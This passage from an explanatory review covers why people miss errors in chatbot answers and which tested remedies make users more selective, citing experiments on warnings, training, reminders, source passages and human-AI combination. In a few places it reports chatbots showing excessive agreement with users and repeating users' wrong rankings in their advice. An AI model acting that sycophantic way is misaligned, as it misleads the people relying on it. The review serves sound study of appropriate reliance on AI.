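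Complaints from colleagues might not do much to correct the belief. If colleagues notice one wrong reference in ten, the worker will hear about 1.5 of them for every 100 memos. That is close to the 2% the worker expected, so the complaints would seem to confirm the belief.

### When the system changes

A belief that experience has made accurate can become wrong when a developer updates the model. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots fail at long sums was right, but would now waste time checking totals from a chatbot that runs code. The interview researchers argue that users of language models never finish adapting because the models keep changing, whereas people could learn how to use a television or an early home computer just once.

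Long experience can make a change harder to notice. Suppose a user has checked 100 of a chatbot's summaries and found 95 of them right. An update then makes the chatbot worse, so that only 80% of its summaries are right. If 16 of the next 20 are right, the user has seen 111 correct summaries out of 120, or 92.5%. Based on that overall record, they would expect an error in about one summary in 13, but the true rate is now one in five. A new user who had seen only the last 20 summaries would estimate the current rate correctly.

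The experienced user could solve this by ignoring everything before the update, but only if they knew that the update had happened and that it affected summaries. Following Bayes' rule as Biswas and colleagues applied it would not help, because it assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same.

An update that makes the AI worse at something is more dangerous than one that improves it, because the user may have stopped checking that part long ago. A user who remains suspicious after an improvement keeps checking and eventually notices it. Even a newer model from the same company can be worse at something. In Naser's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more references than Haiku 3.5, and someone who had learned to trust the older model's references would have had no reason to check the newer one's.

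## Whether correcting users' beliefs leads to better checking

If wrong beliefs about AI cause people to miss errors, correcting those beliefs should help them catch more. Different remedies should work if the other views are right. If polished writing misleads people, changing how a chatbot expresses doubt should help. If people stop looking for evidence once they have an answer, they should catch more errors if they have to think before they see the answer. And if they skip checks that take too long, making those checks quicker should help.

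If a remedy leads to better checking, that doesn't prove it worked by correcting users' beliefs about AI. For example, showing a worker a contract's clause on notice periods beside a chatbot's summary of the contract could help because it saves time or because it draws attention to the evidence.

### Better judgement or more distrust

A remedy can reduce trust in AI without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. At first, the user rejects 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, which is no better than rejecting answers at random. The table shows the effects of two hypothetical remedies.

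| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 90 |
| After a warning that makes the user doubt everything | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 60 |
| After accurate advice on where errors are likely | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 84 |

Both remedies cut the number of wrong answers the user accepts from 18 to 12, but the warning also makes the user reject 24 more right answers. A researcher who counted only accepted wrong answers would miss this difference and think the remedies equally good, and one who measured only trust would think the warning had done more.

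A fairer measure is selectivity, the share of wrong answers a person catches minus the share of right answers they reject. It is zero at first, still zero after the warning (40% − 40%), and 30 points after the advice (40% − 10%). Rejecting a right answer does less harm if the user then looks it up and confirms it, but in many experiments participants could not look answers up.

### Learning where an AI fails

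In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to get the correct one. Accepting a correct judgement earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Objects were defective at random, so participants could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

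Participants gradually learned simple boundaries between what the AI, Marvin, got right and what it got wrong. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One participant first decided that small red circles were the problem, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Participants earned less when the boundary had two parts, such as when Marvin failed on red squares and small circles.

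Participants also improved when Marvin sometimes got the difficult objects right, as long as it never failed on the others. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the difficult objects and 15% of the rest, participants hardly improved, and only about half made the best choice in a typical round. The payments may partly explain this, because accepting Marvin's judgement on the safer objects earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so participants gained little by learning the boundary. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, so people in general probably learn more slowly.

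Chatbots resemble the hardest version of the game, because they make some errors even on easy questions. Their users also aren't shown the right answer after every question. Few people are likely to work out a chatbot's error boundary from experience alone.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate AI if its errors are easier to predict. For example, an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, but only on one kind of question, could be safer than one that is wrong 5% of the time at random, because users would know what to check. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that declined to give references unless it had searched for them would be safer to use than one that occasionally invented them. In related work on updates, they found that a more accurate AI can make people's decisions worse if the updated AI makes new errors where users have learned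 to trust it.

Developers could also tell people where an AI fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and classify satellite images and birds, and gave them short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could help people notice the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate, both of which selectivity requires. A single accuracy figure for the whole system can't help people tell these cases apart, although Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy information made people rely on a system more.

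No one seems to have run a similar test with a current chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving the public plain reports of how models are likely to perform, because few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for them. Researchers could test this by telling some users the chatbot's measured error rates for totals, references and summaries, telling others only the average, and recording what each group checks. If wrong beliefs about AI are a main cause of missed errors, the first group should check different parts than the second and catch more errors in the same time.

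### General warnings and short training

Most warnings and courses teach people that AI makes mistakes without telling them which answers are likely to be wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about health information on 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer. The others read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer. Average trust was 2.7 out of 5 among those who read the cards and 3.1 among those who didn't. Confidence in deciding when to use AI was about the same, at 3.9 and 4.0.

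The cards made people less inclined to prefer AI over web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship. People may remain open to a chatbot's excessive agreement even after reading about its risks. But participants never had to accept or reject a wrong answer, so the study can't show whether the cards made them more selective.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured both kinds of mistake. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian secondary school students to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text also explained how ChatGPT works, how to use it and what its limitations are, and included screenshots of its errors. The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations,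 half of which were wrong.

| | Brief introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Selectivity | 25 points | 14 points |

Students who read the longer text rejected significantly more right recommendations. They also rejected slightly more wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. There were too few students to estimate the effect precisely, but the text seems to have made them more distrustful without making them more selective. It may not have changed the relevant belief. Students who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations.

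Students who rejected a wrong recommendation often still didn't find the right answer. The two groups rejected wrong recommendations 69 times in total, and then solved the puzzle correctly only 22 times.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments, neither using a chatbot, in which short texts did reduce overreliance. In one, by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, people read a warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data, which is closer to telling them where the errors are.

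Longer training with practice has had more promising results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop, where they practised judging prompts and answers in small groups. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information.

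Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the weak prompts, while the others accepted 67%. Workshop pupils accepted 74% of the good prompts, compared with 79% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After using a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

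The pupils seem to have been selective rather than generally distrustful. But the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the later session. The researchers also didn't study whether pupils checked facts in other sources, so the results may not apply to someone deciding whether to look up a reference.

Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily change how much people trust it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. They scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55 against 51), but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because both had heard about AI's limitations. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to stop users' mistakes from influencing a chatbot's advice. After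 users were trained in AI literacy and prompting, the chatbot repeated their wrong rankings less often, but their mistakes still affected its advice.

Presenting an AI system as a black box, as Dreyfuss and Raux did, might work better than a lesson. But they tested which tasks people gave the AI, not whether people caught more errors in its answers.

### Reminders and marked uncertainty

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three ways of changing GPT-4o's advice. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answers. About half the advice on the logic questions was wrong. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

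| Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify it | 56% | 29% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 63% | 42% | 21 points |

The reminder was the only change that made people more selective by a statistically significant margin. This is surprising because the reminder appeared with all the advice and gave no clue about which advice was wrong. It may have led people to reread the question. But it didn't make them significantly more selective about the jars, and with so many comparisons, one significant result could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

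Highlighting uncertain words made people reject more wrong advice, but they seem to have rejected more right advice too. The second effect matters more when an AI is usually right. If half of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, the figures in the table imply that highlighting leads people to reject nine more wrong ones and seven more right ones. If only ten are wrong, people reject about two more wrong ones and 13 more right ones. The increase in rejected right advice could be due to chance, but the example shows why a remedy that looks useful in an experiment with many errors could do harm in everyday use.

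Showing how confident the AI is in the whole answer may work better than explaining the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested both on visual puzzles that people working alone got right 25% of the time. People who saw the AI's probability recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions and agreed with 76% of its right ones. People who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 16% of the wrong predictions and agreed with 84% of the right ones. The difference for wrong predictions narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference for right ones was well short of it.

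These results give only limited support to the view that wording misleads people. Changing the wording clearly affects how much people rely on an answer, but it is less clear that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The most encouraging result, for wording that matches the AI's confidence, comes only from a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues.

Sources may help people more than explanations do. The controlled experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested the two separately. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contained visible contradictions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that sources also encouraged people to rely on right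 answers, which would mean sources made people more selective about which answers they relied on.

Links probably make people more selective only if the links lead to useful evidence and people open them. Few of Ding and colleagues' participants opened them.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several with 199 people, who replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates while a simulated AI suggested replacements. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

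*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that participants often found the designs that worked best frustrating or cumbersome. A company whose customers can switch to another chatbot has little reason to offer such a design.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias the recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

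In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone answered before seeing GPT-4o's advice. On the logic questions, people who then saw plain advice still accepted 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer. This suggests that deference remains a problem even when people have already thought about the question. Answering first may have reduced deference, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

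Leaving the answer unstated also led many people on the bean-counting task to ignore the advice rather than finish the AI's calculation themselves. The share of good advice that influenced their estimates at all fell from 91% to 67%.

Asking users to answer before they see the AI's answer also makes less sense for longer tasks. A doctor can form an opinion about an X-ray before seeing an AI's, but an office worker who had to summarise a contract first would no longer need the chatbot's summary. The worker could instead note a few facts from the contract, such as the notice period and the renewal date, before reading the summary. No experiment seems to have tested this with current chatbots.

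### Making a check quicker

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI's answers. The 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and the researchers made 30% of them wrong. Some participants could consult the whole article, some saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and some saw an explanation written by another AI. The shares in the table follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

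| Help with checking | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Selectivity | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 65 points | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 65 points | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 39 points | 25 seconds |

The passages reduced the time by more than a quarter without making people less selective. People who saw the AI explanation were faster still, but they missed most of the errors. Their overall accuracy was 81%, not significantly lower than the 86% of people who had the whole article, because accepting nearly every answer gives fairly high accuracy when 70% of the answers are right.

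The explanations were persuasive partly because the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes said an answer was wrong. Participants thought they were reading an independent check. Explanations that gave reasons for and against each answer might lead to better checking.

For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of help, but for lists and summaries, people did best with the whole article. Three passages may not include all the evidence people need, and without it they may reject a correct answer.

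These results support the view that people miss errors partly because checking takes effort, but making checks quicker helps only if people still see the evidence. Another AI's opinion is quick to read, but it gives people a second answer to accept instead of evidence to check. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters also corrected fewer of a model's errors when an AI suggested answers.

Irons and colleagues excluded participants who repeatedly failed to open the material, so their figures measure how well each kind of help works when people use it. In everyday use, many people might not open it, as with Liao and Sundar's optional verification button. For the memo, a chatbot could avoid this problem by automatically quoting the relevant clause beside each statement in the summary, but this wouldn't reveal a clause that the summary had left out.

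### Whether people improve on the AI

All these remedies rest on the assumption that a person who checks an AI will improve on it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by combining the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

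Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By this measure, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly change that shortfall.

A little arithmetic shows why the shortfall is so common. Suppose an AI is right a share p of the time. The user corrects a share c of its wrong answers and replaces a share r of its right answers with wrong ones. Their combined accuracy is:

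accuracy = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × c

Checking makes the final answers more accurate than the AI's own only if c / r is greater than p / (1 − p), where p is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects, and r is the share of its right answers that the user makes wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, c must be more than four times r. If it is right 95% of the time, c must be more than 19 times r, so a user who makes 3% of the right answers wrong has to correct more than 57% of the wrong ones.

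In Puppart and Aru's study, ChatGPT was right on half the puzzles, but students solved only 43% with its help. This was partly due to the study's design, because students who rejected a correct recommendation couldn't choose that answer later.

Whether people improve on an AI depends heavily on how good they are at the task. In experiments where people alone did better than the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate.

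| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, correcting someone's beliefs about AI will help less when they don't know enough about the subject to recognise an error.

People using generative AI still do worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the original analysis found no clear effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, found the shortfall again (g = −0.35). That estimate comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. Its uncertainty range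 overlaps with that of the original estimate, so it doesn't show that the shortfall has grown.

In the 2026 analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI explained its answers. This doesn't necessarily mean that explanations help people catch errors, because accepting more answers from a usually reliable AI also raises the average score.

Results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The comparison was exploratory, and the experiments differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. Dividing the work would still suit the memo, because the chatbot could add up the invoices by running code while the worker spent the ten minutes opening the reports and the contract.
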